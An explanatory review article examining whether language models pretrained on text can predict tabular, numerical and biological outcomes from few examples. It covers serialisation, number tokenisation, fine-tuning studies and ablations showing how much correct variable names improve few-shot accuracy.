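# Can a language model trained on text predict numerical and biological data from few examples?

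## What it would mean for knowledge from text to transfer

A large language model is a neural network that learns by predicting text. Its familiar uses are mostly verbal, but people also use it to predict measurements and biological outcomes, such as the strength of a material, tomorrow's electricity demand, or whether two drugs work better together than apart. Such predictions usually come from statistical methods that learn from a table of past cases, and these methods tend to need many cases. In some fields, few exist. *CancerGPT* (Li, Shetty et al., 2023) points out that cancer cells from bone and soft tissue are difficult and expensive to obtain, so few drug experiments cover them, while the scientific literature contains a good deal about the drugs and genes involved. A model that had learned from some of that literature might need fewer experiments. Researchers call it transfer when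 training on one kind of data improves performance on another.

### Predicting text and predicting values

Training begins with a very large body of text, cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the text. Formally, it seeks weights θ that minimize the sum of −log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) over all positions t, where x_t is the token at position t. This process is called pretraining, and a text-pretrained model is one that has been through it before being given the task in question. The main stage of training for *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used 5.9 trillion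 tokens. The training objective doesn't refer to beams or drugs, but a network that has to continue a passage about beams will do better if its weights encode something about how beams behave.

A supervised prediction task has features (the known quantities), a target (the quantity to predict) and labelled examples (past cases with a recorded target). The task is regression if the target is a number and classification if it is a category. The table below shows a small regression task, predicting how far a rectangular beam sags under a load. *Variable names provide priors* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses this case in its experiments. The values come from the textbook formula for a two-metre beam with roughly the stiffness of timber, resting on a support at each end and carrying a load of 1 kilonewton in the middle.

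| Width (mm) | Depth (mm) | Deflection (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50 | ? |

Deflection is inversely proportional to the width and to the cube of the depth, so the missing value is 16 mm.

In a zero-shot prediction, the model gets the column names and the fourth row, but no completed rows, so it has only its prior knowledge from pretraining. In a few-shot prediction, it also gets the three completed rows, through either in-context learning or fine-tuning. In-context learning puts them in the prompt as text, with a blank where the fourth deflection should be. The weights don't change, and any learning happens while the network processes the prompt. Fine-tuning resumes training on the three rows, changing some or all of the weights until the outputs move towards 4.0, 2.0 and 0.5. The model then gets the fourth row alone. For the model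 to read the rows as language, someone must first turn each one into a string such as "width 100 mm, depth 50 mm, deflection", a step called serialisation.

Researchers use these terms more loosely than these definitions suggest. Li and colleagues built their CancerGPT model by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, on drug pairs tested in common tissues, then evaluated it on rare tissues. Its "zero-shot" scores therefore come from a model that had trained on many examples of drug synergy, but none from the rare tissue.

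### Three routes, and how to block each one

Suppose a text-pretrained model answers 16 mm, or something close. It could have reached that answer in several ways, and the score alone does not distinguish them. Telling them apart requires an ablation, an experiment that removes something and measures how much worse the model does.

Most people assume that knowledge from text would transfer through recall of names. Engineering texts use "width", "depth" and "deflection" together, often next to the formula itself, so a model could perhaps predict from the column headings alone that a shallow beam sags a lot. Ma and colleagues tested this on 20 scientific datasets by changing the headings and leaving the numbers alone. In the anonymised condition, they dropped the feature names and gave the target a generic label. In the shuffled condition, they kept the real names but attached each to the wrong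 column, and in the cross-domain condition they borrowed names from an unrelated dataset. If shuffled names helped as much as correct ones, the benefit would come from the general topic, or perhaps from the prompt looking more like ordinary prose. If correct names helped much more, the benefit would depend on semantic grounding, the match between a name and the values it labels.

Another condition keeps the column names correct but multiplies or divides the values in each column by a hidden factor of between 5 and about 32. A model might use the word "width" only to guess that values lie in the tens or hundreds of millimetres. Rescaling makes that guess unreliable but leaves each name attached to the right column.

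Removing the column names from a table does not fully anonymise it, because entries such as "steel" and "concrete" can reveal what a column describes, and so can units. Ma and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which codes replaced all text entries and both conditions included the same target name and units, so that only the feature names differed. A model that had memorised a dataset could still give good answers, so six of their 20 datasets are post-cutoff, meaning that they were published after the training data of all five language models ended.

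With the headings covered up, the three completed rows still contain a pattern: doubling the first column halves the target, and doubling the second divides it by eight. Learning from the numbers in the prompt is the second route. It counts as transfer, since the ability to continue a pattern came from pretraining, but no knowledge of beams is involved. Here the control is a learner that has no text behind it and gets exactly the same rows. The usual candidates, or baselines, are these:

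- Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability for a yes-or-no target; ridge regression is a close relative for numerical targets, with a penalty on large weights.
- Tree ensembles combine many small decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no splits on the features: a random forest averages trees grown on random samples of the data, while XGBoost adds them one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it.
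- TabPFN is a transformer (the network design behind most language models) pretrained on synthetic tables and no text, which takes the labelled rows as input and predicts without any change to its weights.

An anonymised language model that only ties with these baselines has gained nothing from text that a standard method could not have supplied. The choice of baseline matters, because beating ridge regression is a much weaker test than beating TabPFN. TabPFN's training on synthetic tables gives it expectations about how features and targets tend to relate, and Ma and colleagues note that these expectations do not depend on what the variables represent. TabPFN is therefore the fairest comparison for an anonymised language model, because both have learned general patterns from earlier training and neither is given the meaning of the columns.

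The third route, reusing weights, can work without a prompt. In *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) froze GPT-2's self-attention and feedforward layers, which hold nearly all of its weights and include every part that relates one position in a sequence to another. They attached a new input layer, which converts bits, image patches or amino acids directly into the vectors the network processes, and a new output layer, which converts the final vector into a class. Besides those two layers, they trained only the position markers and some scaling parameters. On one image task, they trained about 0.086% of the network's 124 million parameters. The input contains no column names or other words, so whatever helps must be general machinery for processing sequences, held in the frozen weights.

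The control for this route is a randomly initialised network, with the same architecture and the same small parts trained, but with the frozen weights left at random starting values. On computing the XOR of two strings of bits (a 1 wherever the two differ), the frozen GPT-2 of Lu and colleagues scored 100%, but so did the frozen random network, so the score is not evidence of transfer from text. On recognising the fold of a protein from its amino acids, GPT-2 scored 12.7% and the random network 9.3%, and only the difference might have come from text. A stricter control removes the language model and trains the small added layers on their own. If the score holds up, those layers can produce it without the language model.

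A language model fine-tuned on serialised rows with their real headings could use all of these routes at once. If a study reports only the model's final accuracy, readers cannot tell which route mattered.

### How far from language

"Non-linguistic" data varies in how much language it contains, and the available routes vary with it. A table of beams with proper headings and units contains plenty of language. So does a table of drug experiments, where the entries are names that occur in thousands of papers. Replacing the headings and entries with codes removes the names, though the numbers still go in as text. A bare time series is similar, a string of values with perhaps a date attached. Biological sequences are the furthest from language. A protein is a chain of amino acids, written with one letter for each of 20 standard types, and DNA uses four letters. *Pre-trained Language Models in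 Biomedical Domain* (2021), a survey, contrasts these small alphabets with the 10,000 to 100,000 entries in a typical vocabulary of words. An unlabelled protein has no column name to prompt recall, so presumably only the numbers route (here, patterns among letters) and the reuse of weights remain.

One exception is that a model can recognize a famous sequence much as it recognizes a name. In *Genolator enables protein function interpretation using a multimodal large language model*, Danner, Islam and colleagues (2026) pasted raw sequences into GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. It correctly identified insulin, which is short and much studied, and accurately described its functions. Given the much longer BRCA1, it named two other genes whose sequences are not significantly similar. Danner, Islam and colleagues think its training data probably included such sequences. The case study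 covers only three genes, but the pattern looks more like patchy recall than an ability to interpret protein sequences.

### What "trained only on text" leaves out

The phrase "trained only on text" is loose, because a language model's training text could have included the insulin sequence. In the main training mix of *Olmo 3*, web pages make up 76.1% of the tokens, academic PDFs 13.6%, computer code 6.89%, and web pages about mathematics 2.56%. The builders removed PDFs that were more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers, and web pages with too few alphabetic characters. These filters exclude most raw data files but keep a paper with a results table in the middle. The mix also varies between models. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares four open mixtures, ranging from C4, which is cleaned web text with no code or mathematics component,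 to SmolLM3's, which has 12% code and 3% mathematics.

The sources of this material contain many tables. *TabLib* (2023) is a collection of 627 million tables extracted from the code-sharing site GitHub and from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The same two sources supply most of the web text and code in open training mixes, although filtering may remove some of the tables.

Biological sequences also appear in scientific text. *Mining locus tags in PubMed Central to improve microbial gene annotation* cites a project that found DNA sequences in 20% of open-access articles in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. That project also searched supplementary files, which a training corpus may not include. Some developers add sequences on purpose. *Galactica* (2022) describes a language model for science whose corpus contained about half a million curated protein sequences.

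Many current models also train on images. *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring* lists image analysis among the things that large language models do well. After pretraining, developers usually train models further on worked problems and instructions. So when a recent commercial model predicts well from a table, its training on prose is only one possible reason. GPT-2 is a cleaner test of what text alone contributes, but it is a far weaker model.

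### Keeping score

For numerical targets, the simplest measure is the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the errors in the target's units. If three beams sag by 6, 4 and 2 mm and a model predicts 5, 4 and 4 mm, the errors are 1, 0 and 2 mm, so the mean absolute error is 1 mm. An error in millimetres can't be meaningfully compared with one in dollars, so Ma and colleagues divide the sum of the errors by the sum of the true values (ignoring their signs). They call the result the weighted absolute percentage error, which is 3/12, or 25%, for the beams.

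R² compares a model's predictions with a baseline that always predicts the average of the true values. It equals 1 − SS_res/SS_tot, where SS_res is the sum of the squared misses and SS_tot is the sum of the squared distances between the true values and their average. For the three beams that is 1 − 5/8, or 0.375. A perfect model scores 1, the baseline scores 0, and a model that does worse than the baseline scores below 0, which is common with few examples. A model that got two of the beams exactly right but predicted 10 mm for the first would have an R² of −1, because squaring gives a single large miss a lot of weight. In the experiments of Ma and colleagues, language models given neither names nor examples had to guess without knowing even the scale of the target, and their median R² was −13.4. With five examples, the three best of the seven conventional learners had medians between −0.066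 and 0.015, so they did about as well as always predicting the average.

The usual measure for yes-or-no targets is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, puts more weight on the top of the ranking. One can closely approximate it by going down the list from the most to the least likely case, recording at each positive case the share of cases so far that are positive, and averaging those shares.

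Only one of the 39 drug pairs in the pancreas data of Li and colleagues was synergistic, so both measures are easy to check by hand. With no examples from that tissue, GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model, had an AUROC of 0.789 and an AUPRC of 0.111. Both figures correspond to ranking the synergistic pair ninth. In that position it is above 30 of the 38 other pairs, which gives an AUROC of 30/38, and it is the only positive among the first nine, which gives an AUPRC of 1/9. The respectable AUROC therefore depends entirely on the rank of one pair, and would have been exactly 0.5 if that pair had ranked twentieth.

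Random guessing gives an AUPRC about equal to the share of positives in the data, so the chance level varies between datasets. In bone tissue, where 253 of 3,985 pairs were synergistic, XGBoost performed at chance, with an AUROC of 0.499 and an AUPRC of 0.064. An AUPRC of 0.24 would be nearly four times the chance level there, but no better than chance in soft tissue, where 83 of 352 pairs were synergistic.

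## Writing tables as text and fine-tuning on them

The simplest way to use a language model on a table is to rewrite the table as text and leave the model as it is. Researchers settled on a method for this in 2022 and have mostly changed its details since. Li and colleagues applied a version of it to their drug pairs.

### From a row to a prediction

Someone first chooses a sentence template and fills it in from the table row. The model receives the column headings only if the template includes them. For the beam that is 100 mm wide and 50 mm deep, with a true deflection of 16 mm, the generic template in *LIFT* (Dinh, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) would give "When we have x1=100, x2=50, what should be y?" A template with the real headings might give "The width is 100 mm. The depth is 50 mm. What is the deflection in mm?"

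The three completed rows go through the same template, with the answer added. For the beam that is 50 mm wide and 100 mm deep, the text consists of the question about x1=50 and x2=100, an end-of-question marker, "y=4.0" and an end-of-answer marker. During fine-tuning, the loss is usually computed only on the answer, so that the model learns to predict deflections rather than widths.

At prediction time, the model gets the new question and produces tokens up to the end marker. If it is learning in context, the completed strings come before the question. If the output is "y=16", a short program drops the "y=" and converts the rest to a number. When the output occasionally wasn't a number, Dinh and colleagues sampled again with more randomness, up to five times. If every attempt failed, they used the average of the training targets.

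For classification, one can read the model's probabilities instead of its text. *TabLLM* (Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues, 2022) keeps only the probabilities of the permitted answers and rescales them to sum to 1. Suppose the question is whether the beam sags by more than 10 mm, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30 and "No" 0.10, with the rest spread over other tokens. Rescaling makes the probability of "Yes" 0.75. Every row then has a score, which is needed to compute an AUROC, and no prediction is lost because of odd wording.

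### What tokenisation does to numbers

*MOMATUNE* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models split numbers in one of two ways. Qwen, Mistral and Gemma 4 use one token per digit, so 0.4271 takes six tokens, counting the point. GPT-4, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 group up to three digits into one token, so 0.427132 takes four tokens (the zero, the point, 427 and 132).

In both cases, the training loss ignores how far apart two numbers are. Suppose that for the 16 mm beam, one model puts half its probability on "16" and half on "17", while another puts half on "16" and half on "96". The loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, for both, although the first model's wrong answer is out by 1 mm and the second's by 80 mm. Ridge regression, which minimises squared errors, would penalise the 80 mm error far more.

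A model could still learn magnitude from the way people use numbers in text, but apparently it learns little. Lyu and colleagues changed single digits in records from a particle-physics dataset and measured how far this moved the network's representation of the record (the average of its final-layer vectors). Raising the first decimal of 0.4271 by one changes the value by 23.4%, which is 1,000 times as much as raising the fourth by one. In seven pretrained models, changing the leading digit moved the representation only 1.12 to 2.14 times as far as changing the fourth. These ratios are very low, even though there is no reason to expect a ratio of 1,000. The two ways of splitting digits gave overlapping results, so a different tokeniser would probably not fix the problem by itself.

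The simplest remedies change how numbers are written before the model reads them. Rounding 15.98713 to 15.99 saves three tokens that carry almost no information about the beam. *TabGemma* (Schindler, Schambach and colleagues, 2025) goes further and writes every number in signed scientific notation with four decimals, so that 16 becomes +1.6000e+01 and 160 becomes +1.6000e+02. Each digit position then has the same relative weight in every number, and the exponent gives the scale, whereas a leading 1 in plain decimals can stand for one or a million, depending on how many digits follow. When the model writes a number, however, the exponent comes last, and a wrong exponent adds no more to the loss than a wrong fourth decimal predicted with the same confidence. *TabGemma* introduced the notation together with new training and a new way of choosing examples, so its scores don't isolate the notation's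 effect.

More training on numbers also helps. Lyu and colleagues took a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and continued next-token training on unlabelled records, including their numbers. The digit ratio rose from 2.08 to 13.83. Before this training, the model filled in missing values to within 10% only 10.6% of the time, which is worse than always answering with the column's median (21.2%). Afterwards it did so 40.1% of the time, or 44.8% if the training also shuffled the column order. However, the eight datasets in these experiments contain 169,285 records, far more than someone with five beams would have to train on. These results also don't establish that number format is why language models fail on tables. Showing that would take an experiment that varies only the format.

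### Fine-tuning on one table at a time

Lu and colleagues had added new input and output layers to GPT-2 for each kind of data. To test whether these layers were necessary, Dinh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on table rows written as text, without changing the architecture or the loss function. For GPT-J they used LoRA, which trains small corrections to the weight matrices while keeping the original weights fixed.

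Fine-tuning on tables written as text worked better than one might expect when given full training sets. On a synthetic dataset of points arranged in circles, fine-tuned GPT-3 classified 81.2% correctly, compared with 83.1% for the best conventional method and 48.6% for logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary. On images of handwritten digits, written out as 784 pixel values, GPT-3 scored 98.2% and XGBoost 97.7%. The oddest result was on Hill-Valley, a dataset whose 100 columns trace a curve with either a bump or a dip. GPT-J scored 100% on it and XGBoost 59.3%. This is a guess without a further experiment, but a likely reason is that the order of the columns matters there, and XGBoost, a tree ensemble, doesn't use it.

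The method did worse with many classes. On one dataset with 100 classes, GPT-J scored 50.2%, while a support vector machine, a standard classifier, scored 82.0%. In regression, the fine-tuned models approximated functions of one or two variables well but did poorly with many variables. Outside the range of the training data, they tended to repeat target values from the training set.

With few examples, the method barely worked. Given 14 rows of a dataset of vehicle silhouettes, GPT-3 scored 23.7% after fine-tuning and 28.8% with the rows in its prompt, while always choosing the most common class scores 25.9%. Fine-tuning on the full training set raised its score to 70.2%. *LIFT* therefore showed that a language model can learn from tables written as text, but gave little evidence that pretraining reduces the number of rows needed.

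Pretraining mattered in another way. Dinh and colleagues repeated the experiment with a randomly initialised GPT-J and trained all of its weights. Accuracy fell from 96.2% to 25.7%, about chance level, on a synthetic dataset of four clusters, and from 96.7% to 27.8% on the iris dataset. The clusters are random points with no meaningful names to recall, so knowledge of names can't explain the first drop. But the random network also had to learn from a small table what a digit is and how to write a class label and stop. The experiment therefore shows that a network needs some earlier training to work with tables written as text at all. It doesn't establish that training on text teaches a network to find patterns in data.

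Dinh and colleagues go further and conclude that the pretraining has to be on natural language, because two models trained mainly on computer code did much worse (43.3% and 60.0% on iris). But one of those models had only about 2 billion parameters, so size may explain part of the difference, and a GPT-J model that they had first fine-tuned on gibberish still scored 94.4%.

### Better results with very few rows

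Hegselmann and colleagues obtained much stronger few-shot results a few months later. Their main model was T0, which has 11 billion parameters and had already been trained on many kinds of tasks phrased as prompts. They fine-tuned a small part of the model on each of nine public datasets and compared it with tuned conventional methods. The table gives the AUROC on four of these datasets by number of labelled rows.

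| Dataset | Model | 0 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | TabLLM | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| | TabPFN | – | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| | XGBoost | – | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Car | TabLLM | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| | TabPFN | – | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| | XGBoost | – | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Heart | TabLLM | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
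| | TabPFN | – | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| | XGBoost | – | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| California housing | TabLLM | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| | TabPFN | – | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| | XGBoost | – | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

The Income task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 from attributes such as education and occupation. TabLLM scored 0.84 without any labelled rows and did not improve with the first 64, so almost all of that performance must come from prior knowledge. On Heart, prior knowledge helped very little, and TabPFN was already ahead of TabLLM with four rows. XGBoost scored 0.50 with four rows on every dataset, which is exactly chance, so beating it there proves little. By 16 rows, TabPFN had matched or passed TabLLM on three of these four datasets.

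Hegselmann and colleagues suggest that Income and Car suited the model because their entries are everyday words, whereas Heart uses terms such as "ventricular hypertrophy" and T0's training tasks included no medical data. They also chose datasets with readable headings and rewrote some cryptic names by hand, which favours a language model. To see what the model relied on for Income, they fitted a logistic regression to its zero-shot predictions. The five features with the most weight in this regression were all among the top seven in one trained on the real labels. However, the model ranked a master's degree above a doctorate, the reverse of the order in the data.

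In their comparison of nine serialisations, the wording of the template mattered only when there were few labelled rows. Plain sentences beat a bare list of names and values when there were no labelled rows, but the difference had disappeared by eight. Having another language model describe each row lowered performance. GPT-3 added "this car is a good choice" to some rows, and the generated descriptions sometimes left features out. Attaching names to the wrong columns hurt performance only up to about 16 examples. Scrambling the values hurt more, but made little difference with a few hundred examples, because fine-tuning had taught the model the new associations.

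Memorisation is unlikely to explain all of these results, because TabLLM also did well with few examples on private records from a US health insurer. In predicting which patients over 70 would die, it scored 0.70 with no examples and 0.74 with 16, compared with 0.65 for logistic regression with 16. With 256 examples, logistic regression scored higher, 0.80 to 0.78.

### Small datasets in chemistry

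The approach interested chemists because they often have only a few dozen measurements. In a 2024 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Kevin Jablonka, Berend Smit and colleagues turned small chemistry datasets into questions and answers and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. One question was whether a given high-entropy alloy, a mixture of several metals, forms a single phase. *chemistry chatbot*, an article in IIT Madras's magazine Shaastra, reports that GPT-3 trained on 50 data points matched specialised models trained on more than 1,000.

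The twentyfold reduction in training data may not reflect chemistry that GPT-3 learned from text. In EPFL's *GPT-3 transforms chemical research*, Jablonka says that GPT-3 had not encountered most of the chemical literature and that its direct answers to chemical questions were typically limited to what Wikipedia offers. It would also be fairer to compare GPT-3 with a conventional model given the same 50 alloys than with one given 1,000, since the last 950 may have added little.

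The same group's follow-up, *Assessment of fine-tuned large language models for real-world chemistry and material science* (Van Herck, Gil and colleagues, 2024), has more useful controls. The group collected 22 datasets from working researchers and fine-tuned the open models GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The task was mostly to predict whether a value was above or below the median, so guessing scores 50%. For the viscosity of molecules, ChatGPT scored 55% when asked directly. GPT-J scored 80% after fine-tuning on 80 examples, about the same as conventional methods. Here, most of the improvement over guessing came from the labelled examples, and the language model had no clear advantage in learning from them.

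One of their datasets describes imaginary polymers as strings of 20 letters, each A or B, with a simulated adhesive energy for each string. No text could have contained the answers, and the letters are arbitrary. Llama scored 96%, XGBoost 94% and a random forest 90%. Fine-tuning evidently works even when the model can't recall the answers, but with a lead of only two points over XGBoost, any benefit from pretraining was probably small. The practical advantage in these studies may be convenience, since someone had to convert each molecule or recipe into numerical features before using the conventional methods. Most of the successes also involve coarse categories. *Fine-tuning GPT-3 for machine learning electronic and functional properties of organic molecules* reports accurate predictions but limits its claim to "relatively coarse-grained classification tasks".

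### Training on millions of tables

All of these models were trained separately for each table. In *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling*, Gardner, Perdomo and Schmidt (2024) instead trained a single model, TABULA-8B, on many tables so that it could make predictions on a new one without further fine-tuning. They filtered the TabLib collection down to about 4 million tables with 2.1 billion rows, and a program randomly picked a suitable column in each table as the target. They then trained Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, to predict that column from the others, with earlier rows of the same table available as examples.

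The model needed access to earlier rows during training to learn from examples in its prompt. In a shorter run without that access, it gained nothing from up to eight examples and got worse with more. Fine-tuning on tables can evidently destroy a language model's ability to learn from a prompt, unless the training exercises that ability.

Gardner and colleagues tested TABULA-8B on 329 public datasets, dividing numerical targets into four ranges. With no examples, its accuracy was 17 percentage points above random guessing. With 1 to 32 examples, it was 5 to 15 points more accurate than XGBoost and the original TabPFN given the same examples. On a collection of datasets with informative headings, it reached 60% accuracy after one example, while the other two needed 16. Up to a third of the test tables may also be in the training data, but TABULA-8B did no better on those. Its context window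 holds 8,192 tokens, so the comparisons with many examples cover only narrow tables.

TabGemma applies the same idea to a larger model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, using the same collection of tables. For each prediction, the prompt includes the 128 labelled rows most similar to the new one. Schindler and colleagues tested it with all the available training data, on two benchmarks rich in text (CARTE and TextTab) and one dominated by numbers (TabArena). AutoGluon, in the table below, combines many tuned conventional models for each dataset.

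| Benchmark | Measure | TabGemma | AutoGluon | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARTE | Accuracy | 79.3% | 78.9% | 72.3% |
| CARTE | R² | 0.703 | 0.734 | 0.650 |
| TextTab | Accuracy | 84.1% | 83.9% | 81.6% |
| TextTab | R² | 0.316 | 0.518 | 0.419 |
| TabArena | Accuracy | 84.8% | 88.5% | 86.7% |
| TabArena | R² | 0.578 | 0.789 | 0.770 |

TabGemma and AutoGluon are roughly level in classification on CARTE, since TabGemma leads by less than half a point and there are only 11 classification tasks. TabGemma's lead over TabPFN on CARTE is substantial. With smaller training sets from CARTE, starting at 128 rows, it beat the other methods at classification by a clearer margin. In regression, it matched them up to about 1,000 rows and then fell behind. On TabArena, which has less text to use, it did about as well as an untuned random forest.

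### How much of this comes from text?

These are impressive few-shot models, but they are poor evidence of what training on text alone can do. TABULA-8B was trained on both text and millions of real tables. When it beats TabPFN, which was trained on synthetic tables, the reason could be knowledge from text, or just that real tables are better training data than synthetic ones.

Comparing TABULA-8B with the original Llama 3 doesn't settle the question either, because it measures what fine-tuning on tables added. With no examples, Llama 3 scored below guessing, about 50 points behind TABULA-8B. Most of that gap probably comes from formatting, since Gardner and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the model gave the exact class name and then stopped, and Llama 3 improved sharply after a single example. With examples in the prompt, Llama 3 was 10 to 20 points behind TABULA-8B. The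 original Gemma 3 had the same trouble in Schindler and colleagues' test, where its accuracy on CARTE was 4.6%, compared with 53.0% for always choosing the most common class.

In one ablation, Gardner and colleagues repeated a shorter version of the training from Llama 1 and Llama 2, and found that starting from a better language model gave a better table model. In another, they replaced the headings with X1, X2 and so on. This lowered the score by 3 to 5 points with 16 examples, but did not lower it with 32. TABULA-8B still beat XGBoost and TabPFN without headings, so most of its advantage at that point did not depend on them. Some of the advantage may have come from the words in the cells, which were unchanged, and the rest from general practice at learning from rows.

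A network that takes numbers directly, trained on the same real tables with every word removed, would be a better control than a randomly initialised network trained on the full tables. Results from the randomly initialised network would be hard to interpret, because it might fail simply from not having learned to process text. TABULA-8B's table training covered only about 8 billion tokens, compared with more than 15 trillion for Llama 3.

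### Comparisons from 2026

Models in TabPFN's line have improved since these experiments. *TabICLv2* (2026) introduces one of them and compares it with Claude Opus 4.6 and three sizes of Qwen3.5 on nine small classification datasets. The language models got the rows in their prompts, with no fine-tuning. They were competitive with 8 labelled rows, but TabICLv2 was ahead from 16 onwards and used a tiny fraction of the compute. Writing the rows in TabLLM's sentence format worked no better than a more compact format. The larger and stronger language models did better, so future ones could stay competitive with more rows. The average over nine datasets may also hide cases like Income, where names help as much as dozens of examples.

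Other assessments from 2026 draw a similar boundary. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes the advantage of language models on tables as narrow and shrinking as labels accumulate, with tree ensembles overtaking them at much lower cost. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) objects that the earlier successes involved at most 32 examples in the prompt and a few dozen features, whereas real tables can have millions of rows. That objection is fair when the aim is to replace conventional methods in general, but it matters less for a laboratory with ten measurements, which must choose between a language model that may recognise the column names and a table model that can't.

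## Knowledge recalled through the names of variables

Ma and colleagues give the most direct answer so far to how much column headings help prediction when a laboratory has only a few measurements, such as ten. They tested five general-purpose models from different developers: DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-397B, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The 20 datasets come from nine scientific domains, including structural engineering, chemistry, dental morphology and urban transport, and have 113 to 821 rows and 4 to 30 features. Each model got between 0 and 100 completed rows in its prompt and had to answer with a single number, without writing out any reasoning first. Seven conventional learners got the same rows, and the comparisons below use the best three, which were TabPFN, XGBoost and a random forest.

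### What the names add

The table gives the median R² by number of completed rows.

| | 0 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, correct names | −0.335 | 0.346 | 0.547 | 0.745 | 0.849 | 0.865 |
| Language models, no names | −13.4 | 0.003 | 0.311 | 0.582 | 0.762 | 0.825 |
| Three best conventional learners | – | −0.081 | 0.227 | 0.605 | 0.777 | 0.846 |
| TabPFN alone | – | 0.015 | 0.236 | 0.657 | 0.825 | 0.908 |

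With variable names but no example rows, the model's predictions had an R² of −0.335, which is worse than always predicting the average. That is a demanding standard for a model that has seen no rows and so can't know the average, but scale wasn't the only problem. Even after the best possible linear rescaling, these predictions would have had a median R² of only 0.107. Five rows without names gave 0.003, while five rows with names gave 0.346. A plausible explanation is that the model infers from the names which features matter and in which direction, and gets the scale and the constants from the rows.

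In the first two lines of the table, the models did about as well on 5 rows with names as on 10 without them. The same was true of 25 rows with names and 50 without, and of 50 and 100. Over this range, correct headings helped about as much as doubling the data. That saves a lot of time when each measurement takes a week, but the gain in accuracy shrinks as the curve flattens.

The language models' advantage over conventional learners had disappeared by 100 rows. They led on 19 of the 20 datasets with five rows, but on only 10 with 100 rows. Their overall median with 100 rows was still slightly higher (0.865 against 0.846), but both medians pool stronger and weaker models. TabPFN by itself reached 0.908, about level with the two best language models, Gemini 3 Flash (0.917) and Claude Opus 4.5 (0.907).

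The lead at five examples is unlikely to come from memorised rows, because it held on all six post-cutoff datasets. Three of those contain June 2026 records from bike-share and bus services that have published data for years, so a model could have learned typical ridership from earlier records without having seen these rows. The other three come from laboratory experiments that first became public in July 2026.

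### Wrong names and wrong scales

Ma and colleagues' altered prompts show which information in the variable names matters. The table shows how much each version raised the median R² over the matching anonymised prompt when the model was given five examples.

| Prompt | Gain in median R² |
|---|---|
| Correct names | 0.343 |
| Correct names, rescaled values | 0.234 |
| Shuffled names | 0.046 |
| Names from another domain | −0.063 |

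Names from another domain made the predictions slightly worse, so the models don't do better merely because a prompt with words looks more like ordinary text. Shuffled names helped very little, so the general topic isn't the main source of the gain. Most of that small improvement probably came from the target's name, which stayed correct and helped about as much on its own (0.063).

Rescaling the values reduced the gain by about a third, so the models do use a name like "width" to predict how large the values will be. The rest of the gain must come from knowledge of the role each variable plays, which is why Ma and colleagues attribute the benefit to semantic grounding rather than to the names as such.

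The difference between medians can exaggerate the gain on a typical dataset. In the stricter version of the test, with codes in place of text entries, feature names raised the median R² from −0.006 to 0.299, but the median gain on individual datasets was only 0.089. Names helped a lot in predicting the carbon intensity of buildings (0.435) and hardly at all in predicting the strength of the bond between steel and a fibre-reinforced polymer (0.001). In the original prompts, the gains were also small where the columns held molecular descriptors, whose names convey little about chemistry. Restoring words such as "male" and "female" inside the table added a further 0.214 in nine datasets with text entries.

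Instructing the models to treat the names as informative made almost no difference, adding at most 0.014 at five examples, so they evidently use names without being told to. Having the names as input isn't enough, though. CARTE, one of the seven conventional learners, takes column names as word vectors, but at five rows it gained only 0.008 from them, compared with about 0.30 for the language models on the same measure. Word vectors record which words occur in similar contexts, which is presumably too little information to predict how depth affects deflection.

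### What the models write when they reason

In a separate run with five examples, Ma and colleagues let the models reason before answering, deleted every word that appeared in the prompt, and examined what remained. When the prompt named the variables, the reasoning about soil strength included the cone factor, which engineers use to calculate soil strength from the resistance of a cone pushed into the ground, and the reasoning about tooth sizes included incisors and molars. When the prompt left out the names, the most characteristic words were "feature", "numerical" and "categorical".

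The more detailed analysis covers only DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5, because the other models don't return their full reasoning. Ma and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which of the nine domains a piece of reasoning came from. As they added names to the prompt, the median probability the classifier gave the right domain rose from 0.39 to 0.84 for DeepSeek and from 0.42 to 0.89 for Qwen. R² also rose, by a median of 0.25 for DeepSeek and 0.17 for Qwen.

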